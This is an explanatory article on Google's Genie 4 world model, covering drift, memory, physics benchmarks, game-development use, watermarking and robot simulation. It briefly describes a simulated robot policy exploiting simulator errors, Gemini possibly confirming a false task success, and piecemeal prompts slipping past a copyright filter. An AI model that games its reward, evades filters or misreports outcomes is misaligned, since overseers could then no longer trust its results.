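A world doesn't stay perfect for two minutes and then collapse. Objects go missing at random, so a duration means little without a failure rate. Suppose the inspector has a 1% chance per second of disappearing or turning into somebody else. If every second carries the same risk, the chance that he is still intact after $T$ seconds is

$$P(T) = 0.99^{T}$$

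This means the model keeps the inspector for one minute in 55% of sessions and for two minutes in 30%. Several horizons could therefore be accurate for the same model, depending on the success rate required. It keeps the inspector for only 10 seconds in nine sessions out of ten, and for 69 seconds in half of them. Someone who picked the best of several recordings could easily show two good minutes.

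The model would need a failure rate below 0.09% per second, less than a tenth of the rate in the example, to keep him for two minutes in nine sessions out of ten. If ten passengers each run the same 1% risk per second independently, the chance that all ten last a single minute is 0.55 to the tenth power, or about 0.2%. Some passengers will leave by train, so not all ten need to last, but a crowd is still a much more severe test of consistency than a lone saxophonist.

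The failure rate probably also rises during a session, because drift grows as the session gets longer.

### Why errors feed back

The usual way to train an autoregressive model is *teacher forcing*. The model predicts each frame of a video from the real frames before it, so its mistakes never become part of its input. During play, the model has to continue from its own frames. These contain small faults that were absent from its training input, and the model tends to make larger mistakes on unfamiliar input.

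A toy model makes the difference visible. Let $e_t$ be the distance, in pixels, between where a platform pillar is drawn in frame $t$ and where it should be:

$$e_{t+1} = (1+g)\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the new error added in each frame, and $g$ describes what happens to the existing error. Suppose each frame adds an error of a hundredth of a pixel, too small for any viewer to see, always in the same direction.

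If $g = 0$, the model copies old errors, and the pillar is 14 pixels out of place after one minute and 29 after two. If $g = 0.001$, each frame increases the existing error by 0.1%, and the pillar is off by 32 pixels after one minute and 168 after two, more than an eighth of the width of the screen. If $g = -0.01$, the model removes 1% of the error in each frame, and the pillar never moves by more than one pixel.

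Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel out, so these numbers overstate the error for a pillar. They overstate it less for colour and brightness, where a model often has a consistent bias and a scene can slowly become too vivid. Reducing $g$ matters more than reducing the error per frame. Halving the error per frame only halves the final error, while a model that corrects old errors even slightly can run for a very long time.

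Sound can drift too. Hang Qi, a research engineer at DeepMind, said in an interview reported by 凤凰网 that a single model predicts Genie 4's sound and picture jointly. An error in one can therefore affect the other. A change in the train's colour doesn't harm its sound, but if the model loses the engine, it may lose the rumble as well.

### Training on the model's own output

The obvious remedy is to let the model make mistakes during training. In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had their model generate a whole clip from its own earlier frames, as it would in use, and then adjusted the model according to the result.

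A clip that the model has generated freely won't match any particular real video frame by frame, since the passengers may have walked left where the real ones walked right. The team therefore compared the distribution of generated clips with a target distribution instead of using the ordinary frame-by-frame error. This comparison measures whether a clip as a whole looks like one that could exist. Generating clips during training also takes a lot of compute. The team reduced the amount by using a model that needs only a few noise-removal steps per frame and by computing the training signal through only one of them.

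The resulting model has 1.3 billion parameters and produces 17 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 processor. It scored 84.31 on VBench, a set of automatic tests that measure picture quality and how well a video follows its prompt. The much slower model it started from, which processes a whole clip at once, scored 84.26. CausVid, an earlier live generator of the same size and speed that was not trained this way, scored 81.20, and its colours tended to become oversaturated as a clip went on.

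*Self Forcing* used clips of about five seconds, and quality still fell when the model ran for much longer. Cui and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Self-Forcing++*. Their model generates a video long enough for its quality to start falling. The system then cuts out a short window and uses a model that is good at short clips to show what a better version would look like. In terms of the toy model, this trains directly for a negative $g$. The longest videos ran for 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

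That is twice Genie 4's best figure, but the videos follow a fixed prompt, with no user controlling them. The tests mostly measure whether the picture stays sharp and stable, so a video of the station could pass even if the inspector at the end was a different person from the one at the beginning. Google has not said whether Genie 4 trains on its own output. The technique is well known, and OmniForcing and other live systems use it, so Genie 4 probably does too.

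### Remembering 2,880 frames

Training against drift doesn't help with a place that has left the screen. If the user looks at the inspector five seconds into a session, walks to the other end of the platform, and comes back at 1:50, the model has to reproduce his appearance from 105 seconds earlier. That gap is longer than Genie 3's visual memory, and Google has not published a figure for Genie 4's.

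Two minutes of video at 24 frames per second is 2,880 frames, or about 691,000 tokens at the 240 tokens per frame that Google's prices imply. Checking each token of a new frame against this whole history would take about 166 million comparisons in every layer, and the network has only 42 milliseconds per frame. Using only the latest second of history would reduce this to 1.4 million comparisons.

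Compression is one way out. *FramePack*, by Zhang and Agrawala (2025), gives recent frames more space than old ones. In a simple version, the latest frame gets its full number of tokens $L$, the one before it gets half as many, the one before that a quarter, and so on:

$$L + \frac{L}{2} + \frac{L}{4} + \frac{L}{8} + \dots < 2L$$

The video's history never takes up more space than two full frames, however long the video becomes. This method lets a model with 13 billion parameters produce a minute of video (1,800 frames) on a laptop graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory.

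But the halving is so steep that if a full frame has 240 tokens, the frame from a third of a second ago has less than one. This is enough to continue a passenger's stride but far too little to preserve the inspector's face for 105 seconds. *FramePack* can use gentler schedules and keep selected frames, such as the opening image, at higher quality, which would preserve the inspector's face but not that of somebody who arrived later. It can also counter drift by generating the end of a section first and then filling in the middle, but a live world can't do this because the ending depends on keys the user hasn't pressed yet.

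Retrieval is more promising for places. *WorldMem*, by Xiao and colleagues (2025), stores earlier frames in a memory bank, each labelled with the camera's position and direction and the time. When the camera turns, the system retrieves stored frames whose views overlap with the new one and gives them to the model. In tests on Minecraft, it rebuilt places correctly after they had left the context window, while a model without the memory bank generated new ones. The computation needed for each frame depends on how many frames the system retrieves, not on the length of the session.

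Genie 4 would need its camera's position to do the same, but its users supply key presses rather than coordinates. It could estimate the position from the key presses and the picture, but an error in the estimate would make it retrieve the wrong view.

Retrieval alone isn't enough for the station, because people can move while the user is looking elsewhere. Suppose the stored view from 40 seconds ago includes a man asleep on a bench. When the user comes back, the bench should still be there, but the man may have woken up and caught his train, so copying the old frame exactly could be wrong. The time labels in *WorldMem* help the model learn that some things change with time, but they don't show what the man did while he was out of view. A record of events, like the one Gemini might keep, would suit that better than a picture.

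### Physics-IQ

All of this concerns whether a world stays the same. A world must also change correctly, so that a dropped suitcase falls as a real one would. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark to test whether models predict such changes. The team filmed 66 physical events, such as dominoes falling or a kettlebell landing on a pillow. They staged each event twice and recorded it with three fixed cameras, which produced 396 eight-second videos.

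A model gets the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a text that describes the set-up but not the outcome. It then has to generate the remaining five seconds. Some events have an unusual twist, such as a rubber duck interrupting a chain of dominoes, so that a model can't succeed by repeating a familiar pattern.

The score compares the generated video with the real one. Its main tool is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where at least one does:

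$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R \cup G|}$$

$R$ is the set of pixels that move in the real video, and $G$ is the set that move in the generated one. If ten dominoes stand on each side of the duck, only the first ten should fall. If all twenty fall in the generated video, it gets an IoU of about 0.5, because half of its movement is in the wrong place. A second measure compares the videos frame by frame, so it also penalizes correct movement that happens at the wrong time. A third accounts for how much movement occurs at each point, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The fourth is the squared difference between pixels.

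Two real takes of the same event never match exactly, because dominoes wobble and liquids splash. Motamed and colleagues therefore defined a score of 100% as the agreement between two real takes. The best of the eight model versions they tested, Google's VideoPoet with several input frames, scored 29.5%.

OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10%, yet its videos looked the most real. A Gemini model shown pairs of real and generated videos did little better than chance at picking out Sora's. Across all the models, visual realism and physical accuracy were not significantly related. The test puts Sora at a disadvantage in one respect, because its measures assume a fixed camera. Moving the camera changes every pixel, so a model that does this loses points even if the dominoes fall correctly.

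Scores have risen a lot since. Yuan and colleagues reported a score of 62.64% and first place in a Physics-IQ competition in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026). Their system generates several candidate videos and uses a separate model, V-JEPA 2, to find which one develops most predictably. Genie 4 could hardly do this, because it has 42 milliseconds for each frame and can't replace frames the user has already seen.

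### Correcting the test

A low score can be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 target videos and found unclear prompts for 69 of them. Some prompts left out information that even a person would need to predict the result, and others were wrong. The team also found movement unrelated to the event in 59 videos and removed it from the scoring.

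They also changed the arithmetic. The original score divides the total of all experiments' results by the total agreement between takes, which gives repeatable experiments more influence. If the two takes overlap by 0.8 for a rolling ball and by 0.4 for a splash, a model that gets the ball exactly right and the splash completely wrong scores 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%. A model that does the reverse scores only 33%, even though both models got one of the two experiments right.

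The corrected version scores each video $n$ separately and then takes the average:

$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1, \frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{M} \min\!\left(1, \frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the three overlap measures $M$, and MSE is the pixel error. For each measure, $v$ compares the generated video with the first real take, and $r$ compares the second real take with the first. The pixel fraction is inverted because a smaller error is better. If a model achieves 50% of the possible overlap in space, 30% when timing counts and 40% when the amount of movement counts, and its pixel error is four times that of the second real take, its score is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.25) ÷ 4, or 36%.

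Rädsch and colleagues tested six models, including Sora 2, Grok Imagine Video and the open models Wan 2.2 and Cosmos 3. The rankings before and after the corrections differed considerably, with a Kendall correlation of 0.46, equivalent to about 4 of the 15 pairs of models switching order. Narrow gaps between models in older Physics-IQ tables therefore mean little.

Genie 4 was not among the six, and neither Google nor anyone else appears to have published a physics score for it. Popular AI noted in October that Google's examples came without any reproducible comparison with measured motion. Physics-IQ would be a suitable test, since it requires only that a model accept an image and text, as Genie 4 does, and Google DeepMind researchers helped create both versions. The test's 198 five-second clips total 16.5 minutes, which would cost about $100 to generate at Google's developer price. The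 score would still cover only the first five seconds of each world, without any user input.

### Why a realistic picture can have the wrong physics

Training rewards a model for getting pixels right, and most pixels have little to do with the physics of an event. A ball 20 pixels wide covers about 0.03% of a 720p frame. Drawing it in the wrong place affects only two small patches, while a slight mistake in the platform's texture affects hundreds of thousands of pixels. A model can therefore reduce its training error a great deal without learning how balls move.

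Viewers are similarly forgiving of errors in gravity. A suitcase that falls one metre should take 0.45 seconds to land, or about 11 frames. If it takes 14 frames in Genie 4, the simulated gravity is 60% of its real strength, and few people would notice. Google's watermelon demonstration is even harder to check because its prompt specifies droplets in "crisp slow motion". Nobody can tell from the video whether the pieces fall at the right speed without knowing how much the scene has slowed down.

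Some causes of motion, such as weight, are also invisible. A full suitcase and an empty one look the same until somebody lifts them, so the model can produce a convincing picture whether it treats the suitcase as full or empty. This hardly matters in a film, but it does matter when the scene is used to test a robot.

Researchers disagree about whether more video will close the gap, and Motamed and colleagues set out both positions. Supporters argue that a model can't keep predicting the next frame correctly unless it learns how things move, much as language models learned a lot about the world by predicting words. Sceptics reply that a model that learns only by observation can't tell causes from coincidences, because it can't change one thing and see what follows. The rise from 29.5% to over 60% somewhat favours the supporters, although part of it came from choosing among several attempts.

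Genie 4 is in a slightly better position than a model trained on video alone, because its training must have connected actions with their results. However, the actions available to its users are mostly walking, turning and moving the camera. Examples of these can teach a model what a platform looks like from three steps further on, but little about what happens when the same person drops a heavier suitcase.

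## Project Genie: early users and video game development

Until January 2026, most people could judge Google's world models only from recordings the company chose. On 29 January, Google opened Project Genie, a web application that let subscribers build a world with Genie 3 and walk around in it. Shares in several game companies fell the next day, and much of the debate since has been about whether generated worlds could replace video games.

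### From prototype to product

At first, only adults in the United States with an AI Ultra subscription could use the application. The subscription cost $250 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds*. To create a world, users described a place and a character, and Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, drew a still preview. Once they were satisfied with the picture, they passed it to Genie, according to TechSpot. Redoing a still presumably takes much less computation than redoing a minute of live video.

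Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers* links the 60-second session cap to the hardware that Google dedicates to each session. A chatbot can serve many people on the same processors by switching between them, because users tolerate brief pauses in text. A live world needs a new frame every 42 milliseconds, so it occupies its processors for as long as the user explores. If one set of processors runs one world at a time, it can serve 60 people an hour at a minute each, but only 20 at three minutes each.

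At its I/O developer conference in May, Google added worlds based on Street View, the street-level photographs in Google Maps, to Project Genie. In the examples from Google's *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, a user can dive among fish around the Golden Gate Bridge, or visit the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas in the style of a 1920s black-and-white film. The photographs don't show what the Stockyards looked like a century ago, so a history teacher could use such a scene as an illustration but not as a source.

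Street View worlds cover only places in the United States for now, but the same update opened the application to adults worldwide who subscribe to the $200-a-month Ultra plan. Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration and goes live* aptly compares the results to snow globes, since the worlds are small and closed and last a minute.

The 18 November update gave eligible Ultra subscribers access to Genie 4 and opened a waitlist for people on the cheaper AI Pro plan. Users can now create a world by discussing it with an AI agent. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) also lists a community gallery and several improvements to Genie 3. These include three-minute sessions, real-time events and "world chaining", which links several worlds. Chaining could suit a game with separate levels, since players expect the scenery to change between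 them. But a game would also need to carry over the player's character and possessions, which Google doesn't mention in its published summary.

### Terms for developers

The developer version followed a day later through the Gemini API, which lets other companies' programs use Google's models. 凤凰网科技 reports that it has no free tier. The three paid tiers allow 2, 5 or 10 sessions at once, and 50, 250 or 1,000 requests a day. A game on the highest tier could have at most ten simultaneous players. If each request opened a full two-minute session, the daily limit would allow 2,000 minutes of play, or half an hour each for about 67 people.

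According to Google's documentation, visual consistency is best in the first 45 to 90 seconds, which cost about $4.50 to $9.10. A full two-minute session costs about $12.10. Closing the web page doesn't immediately stop the charges, because the model keeps generating the world until the developer's program notifies the server that the session is over or the session reaches the two-minute cap.

The fixed widescreen format rules out the upright layout of many phone games. The API also doesn't accept live audio or video, so to let players talk to characters through a microphone, a developer would have to add speech recognition and send the words as text.

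### What testers and journalists found

The testers who got Genie 4 in October used it for work in which mistakes matter to very different degrees. A film-maker who rehearses a shot in Genie 4 will film it again with real actors, so a lamp that changes shape does no harm. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) lists early game prototypes and this kind of pre-visualization among the uses Google has in mind.

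Genie 4 is much riskier for news photographers. If an archive photograph shows the front of a crowd, the model has to make up the people behind it, and a viewer who walks into the scene can't tell which faces are real and which are invented. Published accounts contain much less detail about the testers in education and games. Google chose all of the testers, so their examples don't show how often the model failed.

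Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch tried the January version and enjoyed a marshmallow castle with a river of chocolate sauce. She found that artistic styles worked well, but worlds meant to look photorealistic looked like video games. Characters sometimes walked through walls, and the controls sometimes failed to respond or sent the character the wrong way. Jay Peters of The Verge, who also tried it, noted that there was little to do in the worlds, which had no goals or scores, and complained of a delay in the controls.

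Google had warned of some of this. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* reports Google's admission that worlds didn't always look realistic. Gizmodo quotes Google's admission that worlds might not follow prompts or real-world physics, which Gizmodo sums up as "it might not work". Other early users were delighted. TechSpot quotes one who declared that "the era of vibe gaming starts" and collected examples, including a world with a discarded pack of cigarettes in a station.

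These tests used Genie 3, and equally detailed independent tests of Genie 4 are hard to find. Genie 4 should be more realistic, but it still responds to key presses with a delay, so the complaints about control may well apply too.

### What a game engine keeps track of

In symbols, a game engine updates a stored state $s_t$ at each step and then draws it:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t,\; a_t), \qquad o_t = R(s_t)$$

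$F$ stands for the rules and $R$ for the drawing procedure. As far as Google has described it, Genie 4 has no separate state $s_t$ that a developer can read or change, and this causes most of its difficulties as a game platform.

Saved progress is the simplest case. When a player takes a key from a desk, a game engine records this in a single stored value, so the player still has the key the next day. Genie 4 would have only the frames that showed the key, and it loses those when the session ends.

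Many games depend on exact rules. In a game engine, a player with 100 points of health who loses 12 with each hit survives eight hits and dies on the ninth. In a generated world, health exists only as a picture of a bar. If the bar is 200 pixels wide, each hit should remove 24 pixels, which leaves 8 after eight hits. If the model removes 25 pixels each time, the bar is empty after the eighth hit and the player dies one hit early. A one-pixel error that nobody would notice in a landscape can therefore change who wins.

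Microsoft ran into this problem in April 2025 with a playable demonstration based on the 1997 shooting game *Quake II*. A world model called WHAMM generated each frame, and Microsoft acknowledged that the health value was not always accurate. The model's memory covered 0.9 seconds, so a player could make an enemy disappear by looking at the floor and back up. Genie 4 has a much longer memory, but Google hasn't published a test of how accurately it tracks scores.

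In a two-player game, the engine applies both players' actions to a single state, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t^A, a_t^B)$, and draws that state once for each player. If Ana opens a door, Ben sees it open. Two Genie 4 sessions with the same prompt would produce two separate worlds. To share one world, the model would have to generate both views together and keep them consistent, even when the players are in different rooms and neither view shows what the other player is doing.

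In a game engine, the same starting state and the same actions lead to the same result if the programmers control the random numbers. Developers rely on this to find bugs. A tester who falls through the floor can repeat the same steps until a programmer finds the cause, and the programmer can then fix it without changing anything else. Genie 4 samples its frames at random. Google could make two runs match by reusing the same random numbers and the same timing of key presses, but if a designer then changed one word of the prompt to move a ledge, the model might generate a different mountain.

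Action games also need a fast response, and many console games respond in about a tenth of a second or less. Genie 4 takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. In that time, a character running at 6 metres per second covers 1.2 to 3 metres, so a player would have to press the jump key well before the edge of a cliff.

remio, a software company's blog, points out that 24 frames per second suits cinema but that games usually aim for 60, which is right. Its claim that higher resolution or speed would increase the delay "exponentially" is not. At 1080p a frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as at 720p, and 60 frames per second is 2.5 times as many frames, so the model would have to produce about 5.6 times as many pixels per second. That is a large increase but an ordinary one for computer hardware to absorb over several years. The deadline for each frame would also shrink, from 42 milliseconds to 17.

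### The cost of an hour's play

Genie 4 costs a developer about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour. A player who spent 30 hours on a game would cost its publisher almost $10,900, and the price of a $70 game would cover less than 12 minutes of play.

A conventional game costs a lot to make but very little to run, since most players use their own console or computer. Running a game on rented hardware is also cheap. Nvidia's GeForce Now, which runs games in data centres and streams them to players, charged $20 a month in 2025 for up to 100 hours on its best plan. That works out to 20 cents an hour for someone who used all 100 hours, and Genie 4 costs about 1,800 times as much per hour.

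This ratio compares an experimental service with a mature one, and the price of running AI models has often fallen quickly. A hundredfold reduction would bring Genie 4 to $3.63 an hour, which some players might pay for a short novelty. That price would still be high for a game people play every evening.

### Why prototypes suit it better

A studio needs a prototype only until it has made a decision. A team with six ideas for a setting, such as a flooded opera house or a town built on a glacier, could spend a minute in each for about $36. The team wouldn't need to save these worlds or share them with another player, and visual inconsistencies, such as a chandelier changing shape, would hardly matter.

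This makes Genie 4 more a rival to concept art and mood videos than to the prototypes designers use to test play. Those prototypes are usually plain grey blocks with exact rules. The designer sets the height of a jump, plays the level, moves a block half a metre and plays it again, to find out whether the game is fun before artists spend months on how it looks. Because Genie 4 produces rich pictures with loose rules, it can help a team decide whether a place is worth exploring but not whether a jump feels right.

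The team also has to rebuild the chosen world from scratch, because a Genie session leaves them with video and text prompts, but no 3D models for an engine to load and no code to make the doors work.

Some other systems address one or another of these gaps:

- **Marble** produces something an engine can use. World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released it in November 2025. It turns text, pictures or video into a lasting 3D scene, which a developer can export as Gaussian splats or as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The scene doesn't respond to events as a Genie world does, so developers have to add the characters and rules themselves.
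- **Hy-Nomas** is an interactive world model that runs on a home graphics card. This removes the fee for each minute and the trip to a distant server. But a home card has much less computing power than the hardware in a data centre, so any model that runs on one has to economize on something, such as its size, its resolution or how far back it remembers.
- **Agora-1** lets several users share a generated world.

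Multiverse, a two-player racing model published by the start-up Enigma Labs in May 2025, shows one way to achieve this sharing. The model was trained on recordings of *Gran Turismo 4*. It stacks the two players' views into one picture, so a single prediction produces both. If Ana's car hits Ben's, the crash has to appear in both halves. This works well for a race between two cars that are often close together. With 50 players, the model would have to generate 50 views at once, whereas a game engine would still update only one state.

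Marble is the most practical of the three for a studio building a finished game, because its output works with the studio's existing tools. Genie 4 is better for an early preview of a world in which events happen.

### The fall in game shares

Investors reacted quickly to Project Genie. On 30 January, the day after it opened, Reuters reported that shares in Unity Software, which makes one of the most widely used game engines, had fallen 21%. Shares in Roblox, an online platform where users build and play each other's games, were down more than 12%, and those in Take-Two Interactive, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, were down 10%.

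The order makes some sense. If people could make games without an engine, Unity would lose demand for its main product. Roblox also depends on its users needing building tools, but it has players, their friends and a payment system, which a world model doesn't provide. Take-Two owns famous series that people would still want to play.

Matthew Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, replied that world models would help the company. He argued that their output is too unpredictable for games that need a consistent experience, but that Unity's AI tools could turn generated video into the starting point for a scene with fixed rules. Karl Slatoff, the president of Take-Two, told analysts a few days later that Genie was not a game engine and was closer to interactive video.

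Both companies had an obvious interest in calming investors, but their technical points are correct for the models Google has released so far. Bromberg's proposal is also harder to carry out than it sounds. Software can estimate the shape of a room from a video that moves around it, if the room doesn't change. But the video doesn't show whether a closed door is locked, which key fits it or what happens when a player breaks it down. Somebody still has to make these decisions, which are a large part of designing a game.

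Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, so the fall could have been reasonable even though the worlds lasted only 60 seconds. Investors may have been anticipating a much later version of Genie. The fall is not evidence of what the January model could do.

### What developers think

Many people who make games dislike generative AI. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey of about 2,300 people in the industry, 52% said it was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% in 2024. Only 7% saw a positive effect. The survey came before Project Genie and also covers chatbots and image generators, so it suggests how Genie was likely to be received but doesn't measure opinions of it.

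About 36% of the respondents used generative AI in their own work. Of those users, 81% used it for research and brainstorming, 35% for prototypes (about one in eight of all respondents), and only 5% for features that players see. Developers who use AI therefore already keep it mostly to the early stages, where Genie 4 fits best.

Game publishers have taken opposite positions on AI. Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*, declared itself an "AI first" company in October 2025 and said it would spend about 100 billion won (around $70 million) on processors for AI. Hooded Horse, which publishes the city-building game *Manor Lords*, bans AI-generated material in its contracts. Its chief executive, Tim Bender, advises studios to avoid such material even for placeholders, because one might slip into the finished game.

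The French studio Sandfall Interactive lost two Indie Game Awards in December 2025 after the organizers learned that its role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* had used AI-generated placeholder textures, some of which were in the game at its release. The studio had already replaced them. A Genie world is less likely to end up in a released game by accident, because a game engine can't load it. But an artist may copy a statue or a costume from it, and the design's origin is then hard to trace.

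### Worlds that looked like other people's games

Peters also tested whether Project Genie would imitate well-known games, and made playable worlds that closely resembled the Nintendo games *Super Mario 64*, *Metroid Prime* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. Google blocked some other requests and, shortly before The Verge published the article, began blocking the Mario prompts too, citing the interests of third-party content providers.

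Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, told The Verge that Project Genie was an experimental prototype designed to follow users' prompts, and that Google was monitoring it closely. Rivas also said Google had trained Genie 3 mainly on publicly available web data. The web contains an enormous amount of gameplay footage, and Google trained Genie 1 on such footage, so Genie 3's training data very likely included footage of Mario.

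Disney had better protection from the start. According to Particle.news, reporters noticed that the application filtered out worlds resembling Disney's. Disney had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, accusing it of copying Disney characters on a large scale.

Copyright protects the appearance of a particular character, but not the idea of a character who jumps between platforms. A filter therefore has to distinguish an imitation of Mario from an ordinary platform game. Blocking the name isn't enough, because a user can ask for a moustached plumber in a red cap and blue overalls, or upload a picture.

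Text edits in Genie 4 make filtering harder. A user could begin with a man in overalls, then ask for a red cap, then a moustache, then floating bricks. Each request is harmless on its own, so a filter that checks them one at a time will allow them all. To catch the result, the system has to check the combined description or examine the frames during the session, when it has little time. Google hasn't published how Genie 4 handles this or how often its filters fail.

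### Safeguards and SynthID

Google relies on internal safety evaluations, staged access and watermarks to limit the misuse of Genie 4. Outsiders can't easily assess the evaluations because the company hasn't released the tests or their results. Staged access let Google observe a few testers for three weeks before subscribers got access. Subscribers are adults who sign in with a personal Google account, which makes it easier to trace and stop anyone who abuses the service.

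The SynthID watermark is the only one of the three that stays with a recording after it leaves Google. SynthID uses neural networks, but a simpler scheme shows how a mark can be invisible to people and obvious to a program. Take a secret pattern $w$ with a value of $+1$ or $-1$ for each of the $N$ pixels in a frame, chosen at random. The system adds a very small multiple of the pattern to the brightness $x$ of the picture, and the detector later multiplies the marked picture by the same pattern and adds up the results:

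$$x'_i = x_i + a\,w_i, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x'_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i + aN$$

The first sum on the right comes from the picture, and its terms mostly cancel out because the pattern is random. The second part, $aN$, comes from the watermark and grows with every pixel because $w_i \times w_i$ is always 1.

A 720p frame has $N$ = 921,600 pixels. The detector first subtracts the average brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and typically varies by 40 around that average, the first sum is usually within about 40 × √921,600 = 38,400 of zero. With $a$ = 0.5, a change of half a brightness level, which is too small to see, the watermark contributes 460,800. That is 12 times the typical size of the first sum, so chance would almost never produce it. A detector can also combine many frames, which helps when compression has damaged the mark in each one.

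Cropping or resizing the video moves its pixels out of alignment with the pattern, so this simple scheme fails. Google trained SynthID to withstand these changes, as well as compression and filters, but heavy editing can still weaken it.

If the watermark survives, an editor who receives a fake video of a riot can tell that it came from Google's AI. The watermark can't show whether a generated world copied somebody's game. It also can't show which parts of a scene came from a news photograph, because it applies to the whole generated scene. A newspaper that published a walk through an archive photograph would have to show the original beside it so that readers could see what the camera had recorded.

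## The Apollo robot at a board game: simulating robot tasks

Google's robotics demonstration for Genie 4 shows Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, playing a board game. Genie 4 generates the robot, the board, and the room. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship reasoning model, splits the task into steps and sends them to Genie 4 as text captions while the scene runs. For example, successive captions might have Apollo's right hand reach for a piece, close its fingers on it, and carry it one square forward.

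The game is probably ordinary checkers (draughts). 智东西, 雷峰网 and 爱范儿's *刚刚，谷歌 Genie 4 发布，120 秒的世界却让我看见 AI 的未来* (2026) all call it 跳棋, which in everyday Chinese usually means Chinese checkers, played on a star-shaped board. But 跳棋 is also a common short translation of the English word "checkers", and Google made its announcement in English.

Another clip shows a UR5, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, holding a pipette. Google DeepMind's one-sentence prompt has the arm dispense liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Pipetting doesn't normally cause sparks, so the clip shows that Genie 4 can draw a result the user asked for, not that it can predict what would really happen.

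### What controlled the robot

A robot normally moves because a policy turns its camera images into motor commands. When researchers test a policy in a world model, the two take turns:

$$a_t = \pi(o_{1:t},\; g), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid o_{1:t},\; a_{1:t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $g$ is the goal it receives, and $a_t$ is a set of commands, such as a target angle for each joint. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws the next observation at random from its predictions. The simulator receives the commands but not the goal.

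The published descriptions of the Apollo demonstration mention Argon's captions, but no policy, motor commands, or physical Apollo repeating the moves. Google DeepMind presents the work as an experiment with Genie 4 and Gemini Robotics, its family of robot-control models, but doesn't say what Gemini Robotics contributed. A caption about fingers closing on a piece doesn't specify the joint angles or the strength of the grip. Even if the movements look perfect, someone would have to work out the motor commands before a real robot could perform them.

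In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that its Gemini Robotics 2 model could control the whole body of an Apollo 2. When asked to put a watering can into a bin on a low shelf, the robot walks to the table and picks up the can.

*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published two weeks before Genie 4's release, describes the experiment most similar to the board game demonstration. In this experiment with Gemini Omni, Argon used text prompts to steer a pair of generated robot hands as they arranged five Scrabble tiles to spell "Argon" in 33 steps. After each attempt, Argon inspected frames from the video and refined its next prompt.

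Google's instructions to Argon suggest where the video model has trouble. Argon had to limit each request to one simple movement and state which areas of the table became empty after an object moved. Omni presumably sometimes left a copy of a moved tile behind, which in checkers would mean an extra piece on the board. A physics engine avoids this problem because it stores one position for each tile.

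### Three uses, with different demands

Google DeepMind says the combination "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations". Whether this would help a robotics team depends on what the team wants from it.

Making training data is the least demanding use, because the team can throw away bad clips and the model doesn't have to respond to a policy. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks Argon for footage of an arm soldering two car parts together. Argon turns the request into dozens of detailed prompts, and the resulting video becomes an example for a robot's AI to learn from.

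But generated video lacks motor commands, just as the game videos behind Genie 1 lacked key presses. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Nvidia and several universities, infers the robot's actions from the generated frames. With this method, a humanoid learned 22 new behaviours, although human operators had recorded it doing only one pick-and-place task. The method can't correct physical errors in the video. If the generated hand misses a mug that rises anyway, the inferred commands will make the real robot miss the mug too.

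Recordings of physical robots include the commands and their real results, but they take a long time to collect. According to eWeek's *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*, Apollo 2 robots had been gathering data for more than a year when Apptronik unveiled them.

Training a policy by trial and error inside the simulator is much harder to support. The model has to respond to exact commands, including clumsy ones that rarely appear in video, and show the right result each time. The policy can exploit any consistent mistake. If mugs stick to fingers in the simulation, the policy will learn to touch them instead of gripping them, because touching is quicker.

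This kind of training also needs many attempts. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, a May 2026 interview, Google's Genie researchers describe simulation as a way for robots to avoid failing millions of times in reality. At Genie 4's developer price, a million ten-second attempts would cost about $1 million. A large company could afford that, but a physics engine can run the same number on rented processors for far less.

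Testing a finished policy takes fewer runs, but the policy must fail in the simulator in the same situations where it fails on the real robot. How accurate the simulator has to be depends on the decision. Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of real attempts and policy B in 60%, while the simulator gives 50% and 30%. The simulator underestimates both by 30 points but still ranks them correctly, which is enough for a team choosing between them. A hospital deciding whether either policy is reliable enough to handle blood samples would need accurate success rates.

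### When the caption asks for success

If Genie 4 generates a successful action only because a caption specifies one, all three uses suffer. 雷峰网 warns that Gemini may then confirm the false success, because it judges each step from frames that the caption has influenced.

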